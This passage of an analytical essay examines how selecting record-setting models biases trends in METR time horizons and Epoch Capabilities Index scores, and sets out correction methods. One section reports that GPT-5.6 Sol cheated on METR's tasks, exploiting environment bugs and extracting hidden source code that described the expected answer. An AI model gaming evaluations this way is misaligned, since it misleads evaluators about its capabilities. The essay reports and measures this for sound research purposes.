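| o3 | 16 April | 94 minutes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 86 minutes | no |
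| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 75 minutes | no |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 109 minutes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 114 minutes | yes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 138 minutes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 122 minutes | no |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 173 minutes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 289 minutes | yes |

A regression through the seven records gives a doubling time of 147 days, and one through all ten models gives 150. Leaving out the other three models makes the trend only about 2% steeper. It also raises the line by 4% in February and 8% in November. Part of that increase is legitimate, because a frontier trend isn't meant to include Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day as Claude Opus 4.

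Of the five 2025 models the announcement lists for the new suite, only Claude Opus 4 failed to set a record. The doubling time is 120 days without it and 118 days with it, so record selection makes the trend slightly flatter here. Both differences are far smaller than the standard error of the doubling time, which is more than 20 days with ten models.

This comparison covers only the mostly strong models that METR chose to measure. Among them, the rule about records makes little difference.

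### Doubling times by period

The choice of starting date matters far more. METR fitted its trend over three periods:

| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (95% interval 162 to 223) | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the 196 days in the last column rely on their old horizons.

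The table compares periods down each column and suites across each row, but neither comparison isolates the effect of record selection, because METR kept only SOTA models throughout. Selection could still have contributed to the apparent acceleration if it inflated later records more than earlier ones.

If true horizons kept doubling every 196 days, or 1.9 times a year, while the number of serious candidates rose from 2 a year to 20, the gap between the records and the true trend would widen by about 0.4 doublings, assuming a noise scale of 0.31 doublings. But at 89 days per doubling, horizons grow by 4.1 doublings a year. Over two years, that is about 4.5 doublings more than the long-run trend predicts. Even a tenfold increase in candidates would explain less than a tenth of that excess.

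Without such an increase, selection would tend to hide an acceleration, because it steepens the early part of a trend most.

The acceleration therefore probably has another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to past data and compares how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. Three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, show an acceleration that reasoning models seem to be driving. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, so their arrival could have changed the true rate of progress.

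The size of the acceleration is less certain, partly because analysts choose the start of the fast period after seeing the data. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fits a line with one bend to the SOTA models and discusses moving the bend as late as mid-2024. An analyst who puts the bend wherever the fit looks best tends to start the fast period at a score that is low by chance, which makes the new trend too steep.

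Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), but they had low confidence in the post-2024 trend because it was based on seven frontier models. They recommended a formal test for a change in slope.

### METR's own sensitivity tests

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much the choice of models affects their forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon. They resampled the frontier models 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the date each time. A resample of 12 models leaves out any particular one about 35% of the time, so the resampling shows whether the forecast depends heavily on a single model. They ran similar tests for the choice of tasks, variation between runs, noise in human times and several analysis settings.

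Resampling the models can't reveal bias from selecting record holders. Every resample contains only frontier models, so if luck inflated their scores, it inflates all 10,000 forecasts. A test for this bias would have to reselect the record holders each time, for example by resampling the tasks, recomputing the horizons of all 16 models and refitting the line to the new record holders. GPT-4o, which led only narrowly, would then drop out of many of the fits.

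The March 2026 correction changed the slope more than leaving out non-records did in the 2025 comparison. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the software had penalized steep success curves, which made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. This tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

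GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 were released 560 days apart. At 89 days per doubling, horizons grow by 6.3 doublings in that time. If the error grew steadily from zero to the full 20%, it added 0.3 of those doublings, and the corrected doubling time is about 93 days. By this rough estimate, the old trend was about 5% too steep. A fit to all models would have had the same problem because the penalty applied to every model.

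### From errors to dates

To forecast when AI will reach a horizon of H hours, a forecaster takes a model with horizon h₀, released on date t₀, and counts the doublings that remain:

forecast date = t₀ + d · log₂(H/h₀)

Here d is the doubling time. Growing from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR considers reliable on its 2026 suite, to the 167 hours of a work month takes 3.4 doublings. The next table shows how long those doublings take at each of the three rates, and the delay if luck had raised the starting horizon by half, so that a measured 16 hours is really 10.7. This error adds log₂(1.5), or 0.58, doublings.

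| Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | Delay from the level error |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 300 days | about 50 days |
| 131 days | about 440 days | about 75 days |
| 196 days | about 665 days | about 115 days |

Moving from the fastest rate to the slowest adds a year, while a 50% error in level adds at most four months. The error from luck is probably well below 50%, since the record rates suggested 5% to 15%.

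When both errors occur together, they add up in a simple way. Let L be the apparent number of doublings left, log₂(H/h₀). Suppose the measured starting horizon is f times the true one, and the true doubling time is D instead of d. The true horizon then needs L + log₂ f doublings of D days each, so the forecast is too early by

(D − d) · L + D · log₂ f

The first term is the slope error, which grows with the distance to the target. The second is the level error, which is the same for every target. If d = 89, the true doubling time is 10% longer, and the starting horizon is 50% too high, the slope error is 30 days and the level error is 57 days.

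For a target of one work month, the slope error would matter as much as this level error if the true doubling time were 21% longer than the measured one. For a target of 2,000 hours, roughly a work year, the true doubling time would only have to be 9% longer.

Reading the date off a fitted line increases the effect of a slope error. A regression line pivots around the centre of its data, so a line that is too steep is also too high at the most recent date. The error therefore grows with the number of doublings from the centre of the data to the target, not from the latest record. Suppose the records cover six doublings and end at 16 hours. Their centre is at 2 hours, which is 6.4 doublings from a work month, so a 10% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date by 57 days, compared with 30 days when counting from 16 hours.

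These formulas convert the earlier estimates of selection in METR's data into days of forecast error. If the line is 2% too steep and 15% too high at its centre, a forecast of when the horizon reaches one month, made at the 89-day rate, is about a month too early. That error is small compared with the one-year gap between the forecasts made at the fastest and slowest rates.

### When scoring decides the record

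Model choice can matter more when an evaluator's judgment about a single model determines whether it sets a record. This happened in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

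METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated Sol's horizon under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Sol sets no record under METR's usual rule because the earlier Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. If METR had counted cheating as success, Sol would have been far ahead of every earlier model. The highest and lowest figures differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 400 days of progress at the 89-day rate.

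Under a record rule, Sol's effect on the trend changes abruptly with its estimated time horizon. At 11.3 hours, Sol drops out of the fit. At 270 hours, it becomes the last record, where a single point tilts the line most. If a trend has ten evenly spaced records, each double the one before, and the last is three doublings too high, the fitted line is 16% too steep.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Discarding the suspect attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data, which explains the very wide interval. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

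That conclusion is probably sound, but it relies partly on the trend. If an evaluator accepts or rejects surprising scores based on whether they fit the existing trend, the trend will look smoother than it is. METR avoided this by applying its usual rule and publishing all three figures.

The rule for scoring cheating could also bias the slope, even if no model's score was lucky. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheating as success makes the trend steeper. Counting it as failure may make the trend too flat, because some models might have solved the task honestly if they hadn't found a shortcut. METR notes that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can change how often models cheat.

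### How few tasks decide a horizon

Critics of METR's chart point to the 14 tasks in the old suite that took people between one and four hours, the range that contains most of the 2025 records.

A simple approximation shows how much each task affects a model's horizon. Suppose the tasks are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, with n tasks per doubling of length, and the model's chance of success falls symmetrically around its horizon. Its failures on shorter tasks then roughly balance its successes on longer ones, so it solves about as many tasks as there are below its horizon. One more success therefore lengthens the horizon by 1/n doublings. With 14 tasks over two doublings, n is 7, so one extra success adds about 10% to the horizon and two add about 22%.

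METR's work supports the approximation. In the cross-domain study, METR estimated horizons on its software suite from overall success rates, ignoring which tasks each model had solved. These estimates were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two.

At 7 tasks per doubling, one additional success raised a model's time horizon by more than Claude Opus 4.1's 5% lead over Grok 4. A single task can therefore change which model holds the record, but it has less effect on the trend. Horizons on the old suite rose by more than two doublings during 2025, or about 16 additional tasks, which is too many to explain by one or two lucky successes.

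Some critics argue that METR's formula produces an exponential trend almost automatically. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, they say, any steady rise in the number of solved tasks becomes exponential growth in the horizon. METR staff have replied informally that the success curve isn't responsible, since other curves give a similar trend. They attribute the trend to the tasks being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, combined with a steady rise in models' raw scores on them.

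The second fact is an observation about AI progress that could have turned out differently. If models had needed twice as long to master each further doubling of task length, the same formula would have shown a slowdown. But even according to the reply, the horizon contains little information beyond the raw score and the human times.

Another objection is that the topics of many tasks are public, so developers can train their models on similar problems. That may raise the horizons of many models at once, which would make progress faster on METR's tasks than elsewhere. This effect doesn't come from record selection, and it would also appear in a fit to all models.

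Results on other tests partly answer this objection. In METR's cross-domain study, horizons in mathematics, science questions and competitive programming doubled every two to six months, so the rate on METR's own suite was not unusual. Kwa and colleagues also found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the SWE-bench growth was exaggerated because the estimated human times for its easier tasks were too short. Since most of these tests also measure skills that developers train for, agreement between them doesn't show that AI improves equally fast at other work.

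METR's new suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and according to METR none takes more than 30 hours.

As a model's horizon approaches that limit, the estimate depends more on the shape of the fitted curve, and even on results from the easiest tasks. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although better results should not lower it. The few real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted success curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Across the reasonable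 methods that METR tried, Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, which is enough to change whether a model sets a record when horizons are close.

### The update of November 2026

METR released newer measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. The models did less well when a task required judgment. In one test, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

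Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days), between METR's earlier estimates for the periods since 2024 and since 2023. These figures are second-hand and rounded, so they support only a rough calculation.

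If a work week is 40 hours, a model with a one-week horizon is 2.1 doublings short of a work month, or about 225 days from its release. If the model's true horizon is only 30 hours, the wait is about 45 days longer. At 196 days per doubling, going from 40 hours to a work month would take about 405 days.

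## Model choice in the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR measures few models that it expects to fall well short of the frontier, so there are few non-record models to compare with its record-setters. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is better suited to that comparison because Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists more than 200 models, most of which never held a record. Luck seems to affect the slope only slightly here too, while the choice of product line, period and first model affects it much more.

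### Two record lines and a bend

Epoch AI fits two straight lines to record-setting scores. The line for 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises 14 points a year. The line for ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. Every model up to GPT-4.5 counts as non-reasoning, except seven named models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and every later model counts as reasoning.

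Each of these fits includes only models that had the highest score in their own group at release. Five of the ten record-setting non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini, and each scored below a reasoning model that was already available. The table also keeps only the best model from any one day. GPT-5.5 scored 0.1 points above the previous record, but it appears under "other releases" because GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day and scored 3 points higher.

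The lines that give the rates of 14 and 6 both cover September 2024 to February 2025, so the two rates don't describe the periods before and after a single date. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other on the day o1-mini came out. Among the curves Epoch AI compared in its April 2026 report, two separate lines with a jump between them best predicted later scores on the three measures that showed an acceleration.

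In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI did not separate reasoning from non-reasoning models. It took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that set records, and fitted a line with one bend. To place the bend, it tried 5,000 dates and chose the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The line rises 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

A search over 5,000 dates will always find a bend that improves the fit, even in noise. The analysis therefore compares the bent line with a straight one using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, and finds an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend. It also resamples the models, picks new records each time and refits the line. In the middle 90% of these resamples, the bend falls between March 2023 and August 2024, and progress speeds up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1. The evidence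 that progress accelerated is therefore much stronger than the evidence for when it did or by how much.

Picking new records in each resample improves on METR's resampling, which keeps the frontier models the same. But each model keeps its measured score, so a record inflated by luck stays inflated in every resample that includes it.

The April 2026 report comes closer to testing for selection. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways:

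- the models that set records
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the running maximum on every day
- a daily line that rises evenly from each record to the next

The main conclusions held for all four versions. Only the version using numbered releases tests for selection on noise, because the other three contain the same record-setting models and differ only in how they weight them. The last version, which interpolates between records, also avoids a mechanical effect in which more frequent releases can make progress look faster.

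The two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are both in the record series. If luck widened the distance between them, all other distances on the scale would shrink. That would lower both slopes by the same percentage, leaving their ratio unchanged. Epoch AI warns in its explanation of the index that a change in slope is meaningful but a slope in ECI points by itself is not.

### How much luck the records contain

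The intervals in the table give a rough idea of the noise. If the errors are normal, a 90% interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide. The interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scored close to GPT-5, and 3.2 points wide for o3, so their standard deviations are about 0.7 and 1.0 points. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 5.9 points wide. Much of the extra width probably comes from uncertainty about how far the scale stretches above GPT-5, which is shared noise.

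Suppose, then, that model-specific noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, which corresponds to a Gumbel noise scale of 0.78. From June 2025 to June 2026, 17 models either set a record or scored within 3 points of one, and nine of them were records. The formula used earlier for METR's records gives an average luck of

0.78 × −ln(9/17) = 0.5 points

At 14 points a year, that is about two weeks of progress. If this luck built up evenly over the 21 months of the reasoning series, it would add 0.3 points a year to the slope, or 2%. Noise of 2 points would roughly double both figures.

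### Records compared with product lines

Another way to avoid selecting on scores is to include every version of a company's flagship model. The next table does this with the September 2026 scores. OpenAI's flagships are o1-preview, o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's are the seven Opus models from Opus 4 to Opus 5. The row for three companies adds Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The standard errors reflect only the models' scatter around each line.

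| Models in the fit | Number | Period | Points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasoning records | 13 | September 2024 to June 2026 | 14.2 | 0.6 |
| Records from June 2025 | 9 | June 2025 to June 2026 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI flagships | 9 | September 2024 to July 2026 | 12.7 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI flagships from GPT-5 | 6 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic's Opus models | 7 | May 2025 to July 2026 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
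| Flagships of three companies | 19 | September 2024 to July 2026 | 12.7 | 0.8 |

A comparison with OpenAI's flagships suggests that fitting only to records makes the trend 12% too steep. The Opus models, which were also not chosen for their scores, rise faster than the full series of 13 records, but most of that difference comes from their later starting date. Over nearly the same period, the records rise by 15.8 points a year, almost the same rate as the Opus models. A forecaster who compared the Opus trend with all 13 records might therefore mistake the effect of the starting date for evidence that selecting records flattens the trend.

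The gap between OpenAI's flagships and the records has a more specific cause. Since June 2025, five of the nine records have been Pro models, which spend more computing power on each answer, and their lead over the standard version has grown:

| Generation | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
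| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Replacing GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with their Pro versions raises the slope of the flagship series from 12.7 to 13.7 points a year, which closes about two-thirds of the gap to the slope of the record-setting scores. The Pro models have slightly wider intervals, so they may have benefited from luck a little more often. But their lead grows in nearly every generation, which looks more like a real change in what OpenAI sells than like luck. Anthropic also raised the top of its range with Claude Fable 5, which scored 4.8 points higher than the Opus model it had released 12 days earlier.

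Whether the steeper line is appropriate depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of when any available system will reach a given level should include the Pro models, while the flagship line suits forecasts about the standard product. Neither choice corrects for noise. The choice still matters, because another 10 points would take about nine and a half months at 12.7 points a year and seven and a half at 16.0.

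The differences between the slopes are uncertain. The standard errors are about 1 point, so the OpenAI and Opus slopes are a little over two standard errors apart, and there are too few OpenAI flagships from GPT-5 onwards to distinguish their slope from either. Still, the slopes in the table span more than 3 points a year, about ten times the estimated effect of luck in the records.

### GPT-4 as the starting point

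The slow trend for non-reasoning models depends heavily on which model comes first. Epoch AI starts the line at the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which it considers the first genuine frontier model in the standard dataset. That version scores 126.2, while the June 2023 version scores 121.9. Starting with the June version instead lowers the starting point by 4.3 points and makes the rise that follows look steeper.

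| First model in the fit | Non-reasoning slope | Reasoning slope as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6.4 points a year | 2.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.5 points a year | 1.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 10.8 points a year | 1.3 |

In the second row, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo also sets a record, because it no longer has to beat the March score. Reasoning models appear to have more than doubled the rate of progress when the March version is used, but to have raised it by half when the June version is used.

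The 90% intervals for the March version (120.8 to 130.1) and the June version (116.0 to 124.2) overlap. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the scores of two equally able models would differ by at least 4.3 points about one time in four. If the two scores share half their error variance, the chance falls to about one in nine. So the March score may be too high by chance, the June score may be too low by chance, or OpenAI may have changed the model in a way that made it worse on these benchmarks.

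METR's time horizons provide a partial check because they come from different tasks. The December 2025 data published by Epoch AI include METR's old-suite horizons of 5.4 minutes for the March GPT-4 and 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, which differ by about a quarter of a doubling. According to Epoch AI, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points when the index launched, so Claude 3 Opus should score about 1.3 points higher than the March GPT-4. Its ECI score is 0.3 points higher than the March version's and 4.6 points higher than the June version's. The estimate from METR's data is closer to the gap with the March version, but METR's error bars are too wide to settle the question.

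If the March score is about right, the frontier really did not advance for most of a year. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and the non-reasoning record then rose 11 points in the following twelve months.

A straight line fits this history badly. The March GPT-4 is 3.2 points above the non-reasoning line, Claude 3 Opus is 2.7 points below it, and GPT-4.5, at the end, is 2.1 points above it. The third row of the table leaves out the flat year, so it measures a different period as well as removing a possibly lucky score. It also fits the finding that progress sped up in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. A forecaster who credits reasoning models with the whole increase from 6 to 14 points a year would be relying on one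 model's score and on a year with little progress.

A longer series would make GPT-4 matter less, but the non-reasoning series can't get longer, because every model after GPT-4.5 now counts as a reasoning model.

### When records change after the fact

A model's ECI score can change without anyone rerunning the model, unlike its score on an ordinary benchmark. Because Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, a new result for one model can alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which shifts the ECI scores of other models tested on it. The top models' scores are often so close that small shifts change their order.

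| Model | December 2025 edition | Mid-2026 edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.4 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.8 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | not listed | 154.7 | 155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not listed | 155.6 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | not listed | 161.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not listed | 161.0 | 162.5 |

GPT-5.2 was 2 points behind the older Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch AI's December edition but ahead of it in both later ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than every earlier model in the mid-2026 edition, but by September it was 0.1 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. This change in rank wouldn't have altered the fit, because GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, scored higher than it in both editions.

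Claude Fable 5 matters more because it is the last point in the reasoning series. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The mid-2026 edition in the table puts Fable 5 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and the September edition puts it 0.8 points ahead, so it counts as a record only in September. Records from GPT-5 onwards rise by 16.0 points a year with the mid-2026 scores and by 16.7 with the September scores. Re-estimating the scores was enough to change this slope by 0.7 points a year, which is probably more than the effect of luck in the records.

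Scores can move further than these two editions suggest. Tech Jack Solutions' *Four Models, Three Points Apart* gives GPT-5.5 Pro an early score of 159, with a 90% interval from 155 to 161. By September 2026 its score was 161.7, above that interval. The increase equals about ten weeks of progress at the trend rate, although OpenAI hadn't released anything new under that name.

This limits how quickly the index can show a change in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could reliably detect a doubling of that rate within two to three months. Going from 14 to 28 points a year would add 2.3 to 3.5 points in that time, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by a similar amount from re-estimation.

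Re-estimation also provides a modest test of whether records were lucky. Excluding models whose scores were fixed, 11 models scored at least 146 in the December edition, and four of them were records. By September, the four record holders had lost 0.5 points on average and the other seven had lost 0.1. Luck would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5 points. The test could also miss luck in the benchmark results themselves, because a model's old results carry over from one edition to the next.

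Dates can change between editions, as well as scores. The December edition lists one Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September edition lists a May 2024 version with a score of 127.2 and a September 2024 version with a score of 132.7. The December edition apparently attached the later version's score to the earlier date, which created a record in May 2024, close to the estimated bend. Without that record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes a record in June. Refitting the 17 points with this change moves the bend about a month later and leaves both slopes nearly the same, so the acceleration doesn't depend on this entry.

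### The line after June 2026

The last record in the fit dates from 9 June 2026, so later scores can test the line. Epoch AI's line, extended to 3 September, reaches 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch reported two scores above the June record around then, 165 and 167. The higher score was GPT-6 Astra's, and MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* also mentions this record. Astra was 1.7 points above the line, or about six weeks ahead of it.

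If selection had made the line much too steep, new records should have fallen below it, but these did not. However, the comparison uses the day a new record appeared, when the highest score is least likely to be below the line. None of the July and August models in the table beat Claude Fable 5, though Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came closest with 161.6 and 161.1. A forecaster checking in late August would have seen that the highest score was still 162.5, about 2.5 points below the line, and might have concluded that progress was slowing.

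The test also can't distinguish between the competing record slopes. A line through the nine records from June 2025 onwards reaches 166.3 on 3 September, 1 point above the line through all 13. Both values are well inside the prediction interval and close to the reported scores. The slopes are 14.2 and 15.8 points a year, so the lines would take another two years to move 3 points further apart.

The flagship lines are worse at predicting the record. OpenAI's and Anthropic's both reach 162.7 in early September, more than 4 points below Astra. Their slopes could still be right, because the lines start from a lower level and describe standard products rather than the best model available. But a product line's level is a poor predictor of the next record, even when record selection doesn't affect its slope.

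Anthropic released another candidate, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it beats Astra by 69.9% to 65.5% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, and by 51.4% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The extended ECI line reaches 168.0 on 12 November, with a prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A score near the top of that interval would suggest that the line is too flat, whereas record selection would make it too steep.

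## Estimating a frontier trend without selecting on noise

Selection adds no bias to a frontier trend if the noise in a model's plotted score did not influence the decision to plot it. The flagship lines for OpenAI and Anthropic meet this condition because their models are chosen for being flagships. Analysts can also meet it by retesting the chosen models and plotting the new scores. Alternatively, they can keep the original scores and subtract an estimate of how much noise inflated them.

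Before choosing a method, an analyst has to decide whether the trend line should follow the true score of the record holder or the best true score among all models. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that test several options and adopt the one with the best result. It defines regret as the difference between the true value of the best option and that of the adopted one. In Smith and Winkler's example with gaps of one standard deviation, regret averages 0.32 standard deviations, so even a perfect measurement of the winner would be that far below the best true score on average. The uncorrected top score is only 0.22 too high. Correcting a record holder's score can therefore make the level of a frontier line less accurate, even though it removes the false slope that appears when models aren't improving.

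### Choosing models without looking at their scores

The analyst writes down a rule for which models to include before seeing any scores, such as "every numbered flagship from these three developers", and keeps every model that fits it, including those that score worse than their predecessors. The noise then averages zero, so an ordinary regression gives an unbiased trend for that class of model.

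The rule for which models to include has to be precise. Using OpenAI's Pro models instead of the standard versions changed the slope of the company's ECI trend line by one point a year. An analyst who fits both versions and keeps the more striking trend is selecting on scores again.

Developers can also reintroduce the noise by giving the next version number to whichever candidate did best on a public benchmark, since the flagship's score on that benchmark is then the highest of several. Selecting models by training compute would avoid this, but many developers don't publish that figure. Trend lines fitted to flagships also run below the record, so they are better for estimating the rate of progress than for predicting when the best system will reach a threshold.

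### Picking on one half of the tasks and scoring on the other

Suppose three models attempt 500 tasks, and an analyst divides the tasks at random into two halves of 250.

| Model | First half | Second half | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.0% | 78.4% | 80.2% |
| B | 80.4% | 81.2% | 80.8% |
| C | 79.2% | 78.8% | 79.0% |

Model A leads on the first half of the tasks, so the analyst records its score on the second half, 78.4%. Luck on the first half may have helped A get picked, but it has no effect on the second score. The analyst then swaps the halves, which statisticians call cross-fitting. Model B leads on the second half, so the analyst records its score on the first, 80.4%. The two recorded scores average 79.4%, compared with a top score of 80.8% on all tasks.

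To estimate a trend, the analyst splits the benchmark's tasks in half, uses scores on one half to identify which models set a record when released, and fits the line to those models' scores on the other half. This requires results for each task, which many developers don't publish.

Splitting also shows how large the bias is. Xu and colleagues randomly split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times. On average, the leader scored 2.38 percentage points higher on the half used to select it than on the other half. Since a benchmark with half the tasks has about 1.4 times the bias, this corresponds to a bias of about 1.7 points on the full benchmarks.

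Splitting the tasks in half makes scores less precise and the choice of models worse. A score near 80% has a standard deviation of 2.5 points on 250 tasks, compared with 1.8 on 500. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) simulated the effect on choices using JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. Picking the best site from half of the data instead of all of it reduced the selected site's true effect on earnings by 26% on average. On a frontier chart, picking worse models would make the line too low.

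In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting worked best when the options were nearly equal. When one option was far ahead, the uncorrected score was best, because there was little bias to remove.

METR's suite is hard to split. It has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so each half would have about 15 of them. Tasks within a family can also be very similar, so a model's luck on one may carry over to another. For this reason, METR held out whole families when it tested how well its success curves predicted unseen results. An analyst could instead split the runs and keep all the tasks in both halves, but this would remove only run noise, the smaller part of METR's model-specific noise.

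### Running the record holders again

An analyst can remove the luck that produced a record by testing the record holder again and plotting only the new result. In the first section's example of five equally able models, the three record holders would each score 50 on average in a second test, and the false rise of 7.4 points a year would disappear.

The new result has to replace the old one, because averaging the two keeps half of the luck in the old one. The model must also stay in the fit even if its new score is below an earlier record, since dropping it would select on noise again.

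A full retest also needs new tasks, to remove task luck, and more models than METR's two retests covered.

A lower result on a retest doesn't prove that the first result was luck. The JOBSTART programme's most successful site, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. The US Department of Labor then had the programme copied at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. Andrews and colleagues corrected the San Jose estimate for selection, but this changed it by at most $3 because no other original site came close. They concluded that the programme's effect differed between San Jose and the new sites. Similarly, an AI model's score may fall on a retest because the new test uses different software or a different mix of tasks.

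### Shrinking scores towards the trend

An analyst can also correct the scores without new measurements by moving each one towards the value that the trend predicts for its release date:

corrected score = trend + w · (measured score − trend), where w = t² / (t² + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in the score, and t is the standard deviation of the models' true scores around the trend. A noisier score has a smaller w, so it moves further.

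Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 60 minutes and a model's measured horizon is 120 minutes, one doubling higher. If s and t are both 0.4 doublings, w is one half, and the corrected horizon is 85 minutes. If a longer test had reduced s to 0.2 doublings, w would be 0.8 and the corrected horizon about 104 minutes.

The analyst can estimate t from the scatter of the measured scores. If the scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.57 doublings, their variance is 0.32. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.16 leaves 0.16, so t is 0.4 doublings.

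If s, t and the trend are right and the scores are normally distributed, the corrected score is unbiased even for a record holder. Andrews and colleagues point out that the scores determine which option won. Learning that an option won therefore doesn't change an estimate that already makes full use of the scores.

Shrinking scores towards a trend line corrects for selection on noise only if the analyst fits the line to all candidates, shrinks all their scores and then picks the highest. If the analyst instead selects the record holders first, fits a line to them and shrinks their scores towards it, a new regression returns exactly the same line when all scores have the same noise, because the shrinkage reduces every distance from the line by the same proportion.

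Shrinkage also depends on the assumed distribution of true scores. Andrews and colleagues examined estimates of how much children's later income depends on the neighbourhood they grow up in, which researchers had shrunk assuming a normal distribution. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true value as rarely as 1% of the time in some areas. The distribution is especially hard to estimate from few data points. Andrews and colleagues expected trouble with 13 training sites, and METR's new suite began with 14 models. Shrinkage can also hide a real jump in capability, because it pulls both breakthroughs and lucky scores towards the old trend.

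### Working back from the highest score

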